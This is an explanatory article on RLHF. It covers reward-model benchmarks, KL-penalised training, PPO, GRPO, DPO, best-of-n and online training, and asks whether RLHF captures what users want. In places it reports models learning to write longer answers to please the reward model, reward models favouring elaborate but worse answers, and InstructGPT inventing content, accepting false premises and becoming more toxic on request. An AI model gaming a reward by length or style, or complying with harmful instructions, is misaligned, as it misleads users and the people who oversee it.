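| Focus | Avoid answers that stray from the question | 98.4 |
| Ties | Score equally valid answers alike, and above all wrong ones | 81.2 |

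The Ties domain addresses the weakness with near ties. "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and a good reward model should give "red" and "green" similar scores. To do well, it has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers has to be larger than the spread among the right ones.

None of the six domains in RewardBench 2 tests taste, so a reward model could score 100% and still choose the paper-jam joke. Malik and colleagues deliberately chose questions with verifiable answers because they considered human preferences too subjective to serve as a target.

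Tests that use people's actual preferences give lower scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced one with a diverse set of human choices. In Wang and colleagues' September 2026 comparison, reward models matched 52% to 71% of those choices. These figures come from different raters and prompts than OpenAI's, so we can't use them to tell whether reward models have improved since 2022. Part of the shortfall must again come from disagreement among people.

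Reward models make some of their errors because of how answers are presented. The benchmark RM-Bench has a hard section in which the worse answer has a more elaborate style, with more detail or formatting. Figures reproduced in *Patterning in Practice* (2026) show that an earlier Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 89% on the easy section and 42% on the hard one. Guessing would have scored 50%, so on the hard section the model preferred the worse, more elaborate answer more often than the better one. The 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 97% on the easy section and 86.5% on the hard one.

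That improvement came from better data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* used the plain Bradley–Terry loss, with 26 million pairs selected from 40 million. In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs, and language models labelled more, using similar human-labelled pairs as a guide. Each of eight rounds searched for new pairs similar to those the current reward model got wrong. A second, fully automatic stage then filtered tens of millions of further pairs. The paper also compared several 27-billion-parameter models whose developers had modified the loss. None did better on average than the version with the standard loss, so the loss formula was not what limited accuracy, at least in that family of models.

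Accuracy still falls on unfamiliar kinds of text. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearch RewardBench*, tested reward models on pairs of research reports, mostly between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens long. The two reports in a pair differed in length by no more than 10%, so preferring the longer one helped little. The same 8-billion-parameter Skywork model got 68% right, and most other ordinary reward models got between 59% and 66%. Large language models asked to judge the reports in words generally got between 75% and 92%. The test may have favoured these judges, because language models also produced the original quality scores, which people with PhDs or studying for them then checked.

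### Does a more accurate reward model train a better chatbot?

A reward model is useful only if it improves the chatbot trained with it, and early evidence suggested that benchmark accuracy didn't reliably predict this. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found that among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reported that raising that score from about 80 to over 90 didn't consistently improve results on newer benchmarks either.

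RewardBench 2 is a better predictor for one of the two main uses of reward models, best-of-N sampling, in which the chatbot writes several answers and the reward model picks which one to show, with no further training. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose from 16 answers per prompt, on tasks including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between the models' benchmark scores and the quality of their choices was 0.87, where 1 would be perfect.

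For reinforcement learning, the connection was much weaker. The team used 17 reward models to train copies of the same chatbot, whose average score on nine tasks was 54.1 at the start. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but decent and good ones, with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5, all raised that average to about 60.

Even reward models near the top of the benchmark gave much worse results when they came from a different starting model than the chatbot, or had trained on a different kind of prompt. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient.

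Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a similarly weak connection between a reward model's accuracy and how much language models improved when trained with it. They trained four small language models with each of 13 reward models, three times per combination, and measured improvement with a separate reward model that stood in for true quality. The correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. The separate reward model was also imperfect, but the pattern was similar when they used a different one and when a leading GPT model judged the results.

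Their explanation is that accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but some mistakes hardly affect training. A wrong score has little effect if the chatbot almost never writes that answer. It also has little effect if the answer is bad and its score, though wrong, is still below the chatbot's current average score, because training moves away from such answers anyway.

Other mistakes can help. Suppose the chatbot already tells the paper-jam joke most of the time, and the joke is a little better than its average. Accurate scores will train it to tell the joke even more often, and it may take a very long time to find the rarer, funnier line about deadlines. A reward model that scores the paper-jam joke too low would steer the chatbot away from it sooner. Shang and colleagues proved this effect for a simplified kind of model. The reverse mistake, giving a mediocre score to a common bad answer,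 can slow training even if that answer never becomes the top-scoring one.

Shang and colleagues used this analysis to build an accuracy measure that ignores a mistake if all the rejected answers score below the chatbot's average. This measure usually predicted improvement better than plain accuracy did, though often still weakly.

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores. A reward model that puts every pair in the right order has perfect accuracy even if the scores are only 0.01 apart. Shang and colleagues cite earlier work by Razin and others showing that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the chatbot writes, because the scores then provide little information about how to change it. This could be a particular problem for jokes if a reward model trained on general chat scores all of them about the same.

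*R-Align* (2026) found that reward models that write out their reasons can pick the right answer for a bad reason. The number of correct verdicts was a poor predictor of training results, while a measure that also checked the reasons had a correlation of 0.95 with those results on one dataset.

Malik and colleagues recommend that developers use the data and training settings of the top reward model on a leaderboard to train a new one that suits their own chatbot, rather than download the top model itself.

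## How is the language model trained against the reward model?

With a suitable reward model, developers could simply train the chatbot to score as high as possible. But the scores are only reliable for text similar to what raters compared, and a language model can write a great deal of other text. The standard objective therefore combines the reward with a charge for moving away from the starting point:

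average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model)

In symbols, with x for the prompt and y for the answer, training looks for the policy π that maximises:

E[r(x, y)] − β × D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy is the language model being trained. The reference model, π_ref, is a frozen copy of it from before this stage, usually from just after supervised fine-tuning. E means the average over prompts and the policy's answers to them. Developers choose β, a positive number, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

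### What the penalty measures

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) = sum over all answers of π(y) × log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

The logarithm compares how likely the two models are to write a given answer. If the policy writes it twice as often as the reference model, the logarithm is 0.69, and if both write it equally often, it is 0. The formula averages these logarithms over the policy's answers, which gives 0 when the two models behave identically and a positive number otherwise.

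There are too many possible answers to sum over, so the software estimates the sum from the answers the policy has just written. Lambert describes the usual calculation, in which both models assign a probability to each token of the answer and the software adds up the differences between the logarithms of the two probabilities.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The formula protects much more strongly against strange text than against repetition. If the policy always gives the same answer, and the reference model would give that answer one time in a billion, the divergence is 20.7. If the reference model would give it a fifth of the time, the divergence is only 1.6,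 although the policy has still lost all its variety.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI also mixed ordinary next-token prediction on web text into this stage, because the model's results on standard language benchmarks had fallen.

### One training step, with three jokes

Suppose the language model can produce only three jokes. The reward model scores the funny one 2, the decent one 1 and the bad one 0. The reference model produces the funny joke 20% of the time, the decent one 30% and the bad one 50%.

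In a training step, the policy first answers the prompt several times. Suppose it writes the funny joke once, the decent one once and the dud twice. The reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.75. Subtracting this average from each score gives the answer's advantage, which is how much better the answer was than expected. The advantage is +1.25 for the funny joke, +0.25 for the decent one and −0.75 for each dud.

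The training algorithm then makes every token in the answers with positive advantages more probable, and every token in the others less probable, in proportion to the advantage. Without the subtraction, it would make the decent joke more probable just because its score was positive, and it would not adjust the dud. The average direction of training over many samples would be the same, but individual steps would be much noisier.

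For example, a simplified step could add a quarter of each joke's total advantage to the logarithm of its probability, then rescale the probabilities so they add up to 1. This raises the funny joke's probability from 0.20 to 0.29 and the decent one's from 0.30 to 0.34, and lowers the dud's from 0.50 to 0.37. Real steps are much smaller and, as in reward model training, also affect other answers.

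Training subtracts the KL penalty, β × log(π(y) / π_ref(y)), from each answer's reward. The penalty is zero at the first step because the policy and the reference model are still the same. At the second step, with β = 1, the funny joke is already more likely than it was at the start, so its reward drops from 2 to 1.62. The dud has become less likely, so its reward rises from 0 to 0.31. The policy therefore gains less from favouring the funny joke further as that joke becomes more likely.

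### The ideal policy

Training stops changing the policy when every answer has the same reward after the deduction, because then no answer is better than average. With β = 1, this happens when the three probabilities are about 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. The reward after the deduction is then 2 − 0.97 for the funny joke, 1 + 0.03 for the decent joke and 0 + 1.03 for the dud, which is 1.03 in each case.

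The same condition gives the ideal policy, π*, for any set of answers. If r(y) − β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) is the same constant for every answer, then rearranging gives:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) / β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the three jokes at β = 1, the calculation is:

- Funny joke: 0.2 × e² = 1.48
- Decent joke: 0.3 × e¹ = 0.82
- Dud: 0.5 × e⁰ = 0.50

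These add up to Z = 2.79, and dividing each by 2.79 gives 0.53, 0.29 and 0.18. No other policy does better than π*, because the objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence between π and π*. That divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are equal.

| Policy | Funny joke | Decent joke | Dud | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0 |
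| Ideal at β = 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| Ideal at β = 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| Always the funny joke | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

At β = 1, a policy that always tells the funny joke gets 2.00 − 1.61 = 0.39 on the full objective, worse than the untrained reference model's 0.70 and the ideal policy's 1.03. Halving β lets the policy favour the funny joke much more strongly, which is an improvement only if the reward model is right about which joke is funny.

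The formula multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that the reference model hardly ever gives tends to stay rare. If we add a brilliant fourth joke that scores 5 but that the reference model produces only once in 10,000 times, the ideal policy at β = 1 produces it about 0.5% of the time. Real training may not reach even that rate, because the joke has to appear among the sampled answers before the reward model can score it.

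### PPO and GRPO

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm researchers had already used to train systems to play video games such as Dota 2. PPO adds clipping and a value model to the basic step.

Clipping allows developers to reuse answers. Writing answers takes a lot of computing, so developers often take several training steps on each batch. After the first step, though, the policy is no longer quite the one that wrote the answers. PPO therefore computes a ratio ρ for each token, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the answer was written. With A for the advantage and a typical limit of 20%, PPO maximises:

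the smaller of ρ × A and clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A

The clip function replaces any ratio below 0.8 with 0.8 and any above 1.2 with 1.2. Suppose a token in the funny joke had a probability of 0.50 when the policy wrote it. Once training raises this to 0.60, the objective is flat for that token, so it gets no further upward push. A token in the dud that started at 0.50 gets no further downward push once it falls to 0.40. Because the objective takes the smaller of the two values, training can still correct mistakes. If the steps so far have accidentally lowered the funny joke's token to 0.35, the full upward push still applies.

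Clipping limits how far the policy moves on one batch, while the KL penalty limits how far it moves over the whole run. With one step per batch, the ratio is always 1 and clipping has no effect. Lambert says taking one step per batch is common when training language models. The Tülu 3 team took four steps per batch with its smaller models, but only one with the 405-billion-parameter model, to keep training stable.

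The value model is another copy of the language model, trained to predict the final reward, after KL deductions, from each point in an answer. PPO uses these predictions as the "expected" in "better than expected", which lets it give different tokens different advantages. If a joke has a promising set-up and a feeble punchline, a good value model's prediction will fall at the punchline, so the tokens there get the most negative advantages. But the value model takes a lot of memory, on top of the policy, the reference model and the reward model, and researchers haven't settled on a good way to train one from a language model.

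DeepSeek's group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a value model. The policy generates a group of answers to the same prompt, and the group's average reward serves as the expected reward, as in the three-joke example. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO penalises a good set-up as much as the bad punchline that follows it. The two can be distinguished only with many more samples.

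The original version of GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, a measure of how spread out they are. In the joke example this is 0.83, so the advantages become +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90. Because of this division, four jokes scored 1.00, 1.01, 1.02 and 1.03 get the same advantages as four jokes scored 0, 1, 2 and 3. When a reward model gives jokes nearly equal scores, GRPO therefore amplifies the tiny differences, including those that are only noise. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Lambert notes that, when problems have right and wrong answers, this variant gives less weight to hard problems for which only one answer in the group was correct, and these can be the most useful for training.

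PPO traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. Many developers who train reasoning models on verifiable rewards have dropped the penalty. Dropping it is less risky when a program checks the answers than when a reward model estimates their quality. Most RLHF implementations still had a KL penalty in 2026.

### DPO: training directly on the comparisons

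Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the formula for the ideal policy also works backwards. If you know the policy, you can work out the rewards for which it would be ideal:

r(y) = β × log(π*(y) / π_ref(y)) + β × log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model only needs the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels:

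r(A) − r(B) = β × log(π*(A) / π_ref(A)) − β × log(π*(B) / π_ref(B))

This holds for the three jokes. For example, at β = 1, the right-hand side for the funny and decent jokes is 0.97 − (−0.03) = 1, which equals the difference between their scores of 2 and 1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) puts this expression into the loss that developers use to train reward models:

loss = −log σ(β × log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β × log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

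This loss trains the policy directly, so DPO needs no separate reward model. It needs only a file of comparisons, with no newly written answers. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both logarithms are 0 and the formula predicts a 50% chance of each choice. Training on each comparison then makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. As in reward model training, the update is largest where the prediction is most wrong. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

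In the printer joke example, 70 of 100 raters preferred joke A to joke B. If the reference model tells both jokes equally often and β is 1, perfect training on these choices gives a policy that tells A 70% of the time and B 30%, matching the raters' split. At β = 0.5, the policy tells A 84% of the time. A smaller β thus makes the policy favour the majority's choice more strongly. Ideal training with a separate reward model has the same effect.

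A weakness of DPO is that its loss can improve while both the chosen and rejected answers become less likely, because it depends only on how their probabilities change relative to each other. For example, the loss improves if the probability of the chosen answer falls by half and that of the rejected answer falls by nine tenths. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be ones no rater has seen. Lambert says this often happens in practice, and that its exact impact is not well understood.

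In the original experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and matched or beat it at summarization and single-turn dialogue. Developers of open models adopted DPO after the release of Zephyr-β, a small chatbot, in October 2023, once they had found that it needed surprisingly low learning rates. Meta used it for Llama 3. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance with far fewer resources.

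### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling needs no further training, because the reward model is only used to pick the highest-scoring of n answers. With the three jokes and n = 4, the user sees the dud only if all four samples are duds, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6%. The user sees the funny joke if at least one sample is the funny joke, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The decent joke gets the remaining 35%. The KL divergence from the reference model is 0.56, which falls between those of the ideal policies at β = 1 and β = 0.5.

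The drawback is that every request needs four times as much writing. Lambert says companies often use related techniques in the "Pro" tiers of their chat products, which use extra computing for each query.

Developers can instead generate and score the extra answers once, during training, and fine-tune the model to imitate the winners. This method, called rejection sampling, commonly uses 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. Meta used it for Llama 2. Developers may keep the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers overall. The first seems safer because a reward model's scores aren't comparable across prompts, so choosing overall winners could fill the training set with whichever kind of request happens to score high.

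### Fresh answers or fixed ones?

Standard DPO is an offline method, which trains on answers collected beforehand. PPO and GRPO are online methods, which train on answers the policy has just written. It isn't obvious that online training should do better, because scoring new answers with a reward model adds no new human judgements. The reward model's only information about raters' preferences comes from the same comparisons that DPO trains on. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved that under idealised conditions, including perfect optimisation, the two approaches lead to the same policy.

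Online training usually works better than offline training in practice. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta compared the two in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For general chat, all the methods used the same reward model. In offline DPO, the starting model wrote all the answers. In the other versions of DPO, the answers came from a copy of the model that was updated after every training step or every few steps. Separate runs used mathematics problems with checkable answers.

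| Method | Which model wrote the answers | Chat: win rate on AlpacaEval | Maths: correct on Math500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 32.0% | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | Starting model | 39.4% | 53.7% |
| Semi-online DPO | Copy refreshed every 10 steps | 61.1% | 57.2% |
| Online DPO | Current model | 62.8% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | Current model | 59.1% | 58.1% |

The AlpacaEval figures show how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a standard one, corrected for length. The length correction matters because the reward model scored long answers higher and the policies learned to write them. Fresh answers made a large difference in chat, and the choice between DPO and GRPO made a small one. Refreshing the copy every ten steps was nearly as good as refreshing it every step, and lets many machines write answers in parallel. These results come from a single small model, and an AI judge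 scored the chat answers.

Swamy and colleagues used summaries to investigate why fresh answers help even though they contain no new information about people. They used the DPO loss for both approaches so that only the data differed. For the online version, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, and a reward model trained on the original comparisons picked the best and the worst as a new pair. Training on these pairs improved even a model that had already been through DPO on the original comparisons. The gain didn't come from having more examples, because nearly tripling the number of prompts barely helped.

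Their preferred explanation is that good summaries are easier to recognise than to write. A reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches for a policy that does well by that rule, whereas offline training has to learn how to write well directly from the same comparisons. They found that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries about as well as one the same size as the policy, which supports this explanation. The same may be true of jokes, since many people who can't write a good joke can recognise one, but the experiments covered only summaries.

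Two papers from 2026 support this conclusion. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* also identifies the separate preference model as the main reason for the gap, and introduces an offline method that transfers some of that model's knowledge to the policy. The method beat existing offline methods on chat benchmarks. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* proves that learning only from the starting model's answers can be exponentially less efficient than learning from the policy's own answers as it improves.

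Even with fresh answers, online preference training is still limited by what the model actually writes, according to the survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026). If the model never comes up with a particular brilliant joke, resampling won't teach it to tell that joke.

Fixed data can still produce good models. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, developers paired answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter version, and treated the larger model's answer as the preferred one. The theory, called delta learning, is that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which models wrote them. Such pairs need no rater. But the two models differ mostly in competence, so the pairs probably contain little information about which of two competent jokes is funnier.

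### What openly documented models use

Most of the recipes that developers have published since late 2024 combine several of these methods, as Lambert's survey of them shows:

| Model | Main steps after the first supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | DPO, with some of the answers from the model itself, then PPO with verifiable rewards |
| DeepSeek R1 | GRPO on reasoning problems, then rejection sampling to make about 800,000 examples, then a mix of verifiable rewards and preference reward models |
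| Olmo 3 Think | DPO on fixed pairs, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards |
| GLM-5 | Three stages of reinforcement learning, then distillation |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | Separate specialists, then distillation into one model |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | More than ten specialists, then two rounds of distillation |
| Kimi K3 | Nine specialists, then distillation |
| DeepSeek V4 | More than ten specialists, then distillation |

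The last five recipes use multi-teacher on-policy distillation, which Xiaomi first documented in its modern form for MiMo-V2-Flash. Developers train specialist models with supervised fine-tuning and a lot of reinforcement learning. The final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the token probabilities that the relevant specialist assigns to them. This also trains the model on fresh answers, but with the specialists' probabilities in place of a reward model's score.

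Lambert still recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on synthetic comparisons, because it is cheap and simple and the data usually matters more than the algorithm. He expects reinforcement learning to keep its advantage in the long run, since companies' tools for reasoning models also work for preferences.

Lanchantin and colleagues found one reason to combine preference rewards with verifiable ones. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct only on chat, its Math500 score fell from 47% to 35%. When they instead trained it on chat and mathematics together, the score rose to 57%, and its chat win rate was 66%, slightly higher than after training on chat alone.

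## Does the method make models do what people want?

OpenAI said it wanted InstructGPT to act as its users intend. Ouyang and colleagues include explicit intentions, such as an instruction to answer in two paragraphs or less, and implicit ones that people rarely type, such as wanting an answer that is true and free of bias or abuse. They summarize all of these as "helpful, honest, and harmless".

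Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are all hard to measure. The InstructGPT team measured helpfulness mainly by raters' preferences, but the raters had to guess what the person who wrote the prompt had wanted. Testing honesty would mean comparing an answer with what the model internally represents as true. Nobody could read that out of InstructGPT, so the team checked whether its statements were true instead. For harm, they first asked raters whether an answer was potentially harmful, but this took too much speculation about how people would use the text, so they switched to narrower yes-or-no questions.

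### Summaries that beat the originals

The first strong evidence came from a narrower task, summarizing Reddit posts. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used posts whose writers had added short summaries. They trained some models only to imitate those summaries, and trained others further with RLHF on about 65,000 comparisons. Raters preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model to the writers' own 61% of the time, but preferred those of an imitation model about ten times its size only 43% of the time.

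In one of the posts, a 20-year-old man asks for tips because he is cycling to the beach tomorrow for his first ever date. The imitation model's summary mentions the date and the beach, but not that it is his first date. The feedback model's summary includes that detail, and also says that he is cycling and that he is nervous.

It is also longer, which was typical. For models with 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. Raters preferred the output of the feedback model of that size to the posters' own roughly 70% of the time, or about 65% after a correction for length.

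A bigger problem is that the two kinds of model learned from data of different quality. The imitation models copied whatever Reddit users had written, while the feedback models learned from thousands of hours of work by closely supervised raters. A fairer test would have paid people to spend the same hours writing excellent summaries for a model to imitate, but Stiennon and colleagues say they couldn't afford it. Their result is good evidence that the whole procedure works, but some of the gain may have come from the careful labour rather than the comparisons.

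### InstructGPT against GPT-3

With InstructGPT, OpenAI tried the method on whatever its customers asked for. Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. They preferred the largest InstructGPT, which was the same size as GPT-3, 85% of the time. This fell to 71% when GPT-3 got a prompt with worked examples to put it into an instruction-following mode. (Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best such prompt.)

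Those figures combine the effects of imitation and RLHF. Raters preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size whose training had stopped after supervised fine-tuning, a comparison that separates the two effects. Raters who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences, and the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. But hired raters made all these judgements, not the customers.

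InstructGPT sometimes followed instructions much better than GPT-3. When the researchers asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, while InstructGPT wrote the story. InstructGPT had seen very few examples like this, since over 96% of its training data was in English, but the researchers did choose the prompt to illustrate the point.

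Results on the unstated wishes were more mixed. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the user's text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, it gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest version did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, the advantage disappeared. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3. Two tests of social bias found no improvement.

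This is roughly what you would expect from raters who had been putting helpfulness first. The model got much better at following instructions, including instructions to do something bad. It also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it gave several theories and attributed one to "some experts".

During RLHF, scores fell on benchmarks for reading comprehension, sentence completion and translation from French. Researchers call such a drop an alignment tax. Increasing the KL penalty didn't fully restore the scores and greatly lowered the reward. OpenAI eventually mixed in web text, which worked better and had little effect on raters' preferences. This reduced the drops on every test and took the model past GPT-3 on sentence completion, but the model remained somewhat worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension and translation.

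### Is it only style?

Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing OpenAI used to train GPT-3. If so little training makes such a difference, perhaps the base model already had the abilities and only needed to learn how to present them.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, tested this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. If it is right, a small set of examples should be enough. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on just 1,000 prompts and answers, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning, and asked crowd workers to compare its answers to 300 new prompts with those of leading chatbots:

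| Compared with | LIMA's answer at least as good |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43% |
| Claude | 46% |
| Bard | 58% |
| DaVinci003 | 65% |

DaVinci003 was an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, but the last row is only weak evidence against the method, because the percentages include ties and the models being compared had different base models as well as different post-training. Nobody trained LIMA's base model with RLHF and compared the result with LIMA.

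Human preferences also got into LIMA through votes. Of the 1,000 examples, 400 were top-voted answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, so thousands of readers had already done some of the comparing. Selecting by votes didn't work for Reddit, where witty or sarcastic comments often get more votes than informative ones, so the researchers chose those examples by hand to keep the style of a helpful assistant.

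Lambert replied in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He agrees that post-training mostly draws out abilities latent in the base model, and compares it to Formula 1, where teams keep roughly the same chassis and engine all season but gain a lot of speed by changing everything else. But he rejects the word "superficial". A few thousand examples can raise scores on chat benchmarks, he says, but this doesn't always carry over to harder tasks. Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems can teach a base model to write out long chains of reasoning, after which it scores higher on a wide range of reasoning tests.

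That is a good argument against dismissing post-training, but a weaker one for RLHF in particular, because the rewards for mathematics come from checking answers rather than from human raters.

Part of the disagreement is about words. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis has no definition of "knowledge" or "capabilities", and that its supporters have used three rather different kinds of evidence: that a few examples are enough, that changing a few parameters is, and that a good prompt is. The paper proposes measuring the length of the shortest program that gets a given performance out of a model, and post-training makes that program far shorter. On this definition, an ability can be present in the base model and still be very hard to access, which makes the positions of Lambert and the LIMA team look closer than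 their wording suggests.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) argues that experiments like LIMA don't measure how much of what ordinary alignment teaches is superficial. They show only that superficial methods can align a model to some degree.

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that the choice between imitation and reinforcement learning matters less than what information the training supplies. Imitation can teach a model something new, but only if the examples contain it, because nothing in the imitation loss would otherwise lead the model to discover it. By the same reasoning, a thousand examples of clear, polite answers could make a model clear and polite, but would be unlikely to make it funny unless some of them were funny.

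### Does it carry over to new kinds of request?

A model that has only picked up a surface style might do badly on requests unlike those in its training. Lambert claims in his textbook that RLHF generalises far better than imitation. Stiennon and colleagues had earlier reported something similar. Their models, trained only on Reddit posts, also wrote good summaries of news articles, and the largest did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

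*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared imitation with RLHF on the same 7-billion-parameter Llama base model, using GPT-4 as the judge. RLHF gave better results on every test, whether or not the material was familiar to the model. But when the task moved from Reddit posts to news articles, both kinds of model got worse by about the same amount. The RLHF model was better on news mainly because it had already been better on Reddit posts.

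For general instructions, both models again lost about the same amount of performance on a moderately different set of prompts, although RLHF's lead in direct comparisons grew by about 3.5%. The RLHF model lost much less on the hardest test, where each prompt contained several steps that often built on one another. Kirk and colleagues suggest that this may explain why RLHF models do so well in practice, since users make many requests that developers didn't anticipate. The explanation is plausible but rests on one test set, and the improvement came with a substantial loss of variety in the summaries.

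Best-of-16 sampling from the imitation model beat RLHF on summaries. On instructions it did worse than RLHF but still better than imitation alone. So a good part of the benefit seems to come from having a reward model at all.

In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) proved a limit on how much performance can drop between the training data and new data of the same kind. The limit shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so four times the data halves it. The proof assumes a simple linear reward model and data that cover the important features. The result gives a reason to expect RLHF to generalise, but doesn't compare RLHF with imitation.

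### Preferred or helpful?

Nearly all of this evidence measures whether people liked an answer shortly after reading it, which doesn't show whether they would have been better off with the answer they liked less.

An experiment at Microsoft Research suggests that they sometimes would. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people in the United States write two professional briefs with help from GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and the other about hybrid working at a client company. For the first brief, 153 randomly chosen participants saw extra panels after their initial request, with questions about who the reader was, what the brief should achieve and how to break up the task. The other 144 used an ordinary chat window next to their document. Everyone used the ordinary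 version for the second brief.

The panels improved the first brief by 0.29 standard deviations, which would put the average brief written with them ahead of about 61% of those written without them. On the second brief, when the panels were gone, the group that had used them kept an advantage of 0.21 standard deviations. Yet people in that group rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control.

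| | With panels | Ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time on first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Mental load during first brief (1–10) | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Recalled the topic of the first brief three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |
| Recalled the topic of the second brief three days later | 54.4% | 38.0% |

A language model, GPT-5.4, scored the briefs on seven criteria after software had removed the formatting. Its scores agreed only moderately with those of human raters, but the people who rated a sample of 107 briefs gave the panels a larger advantage than the model's scores did. These people saw the formatted versions, so tidier layout may have added to the panels' advantage. The memory results are less certain, because only 159 people came back for the follow-up and the team had not registered its analysis in advance.

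The participants weren't obviously wrong, either. The panels took up over 11 minutes of their time and raised the average score by about 0.09 on a scale from 1 to 4, which somebody with a deadline could reasonably call unhelpful. But they couldn't know that their briefs were better, because each person saw only one version of the first task. Kewenig and colleagues compare this to research on teaching, where students in active classes learn more but feel that they have learned less.

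The experiment changed the interface and didn't train a model on ratings. But a company that chose between the two designs by asking users how helpful the AI was would have picked the one that produced worse briefs. A reward model trained on such ratings would have the same problem, because the data doesn't include how the work turned out.

A gap between ratings and results won't show up everywhere. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) compared assistants with personas ranging from objective to strongly sycophantic in a writing task. People improved their texts by 0.34 points out of 5 with the objective assistant and 0.24 with the most flattering one, but the final texts did not detectably differ after adjustment for the quality of the first drafts. The estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small difference. People also had only about three exchanges with the assistant per task, which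 left little time for flattery to do much harm to the writing.

### Whose intent?

InstructGPT's raters decided which answers were better, but OpenAI's researchers wrote the raters' instructions and answered their questions about difficult cases. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility about what one knows. For example, when asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

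The prompts came from customers, whose interests can also differ from those of the people who use their products. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible. Raters couldn't have allowed for this, because they didn't know what product a prompt was for. The customers weren't a cross-section of the public either. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waiting list that had started with its own employees.

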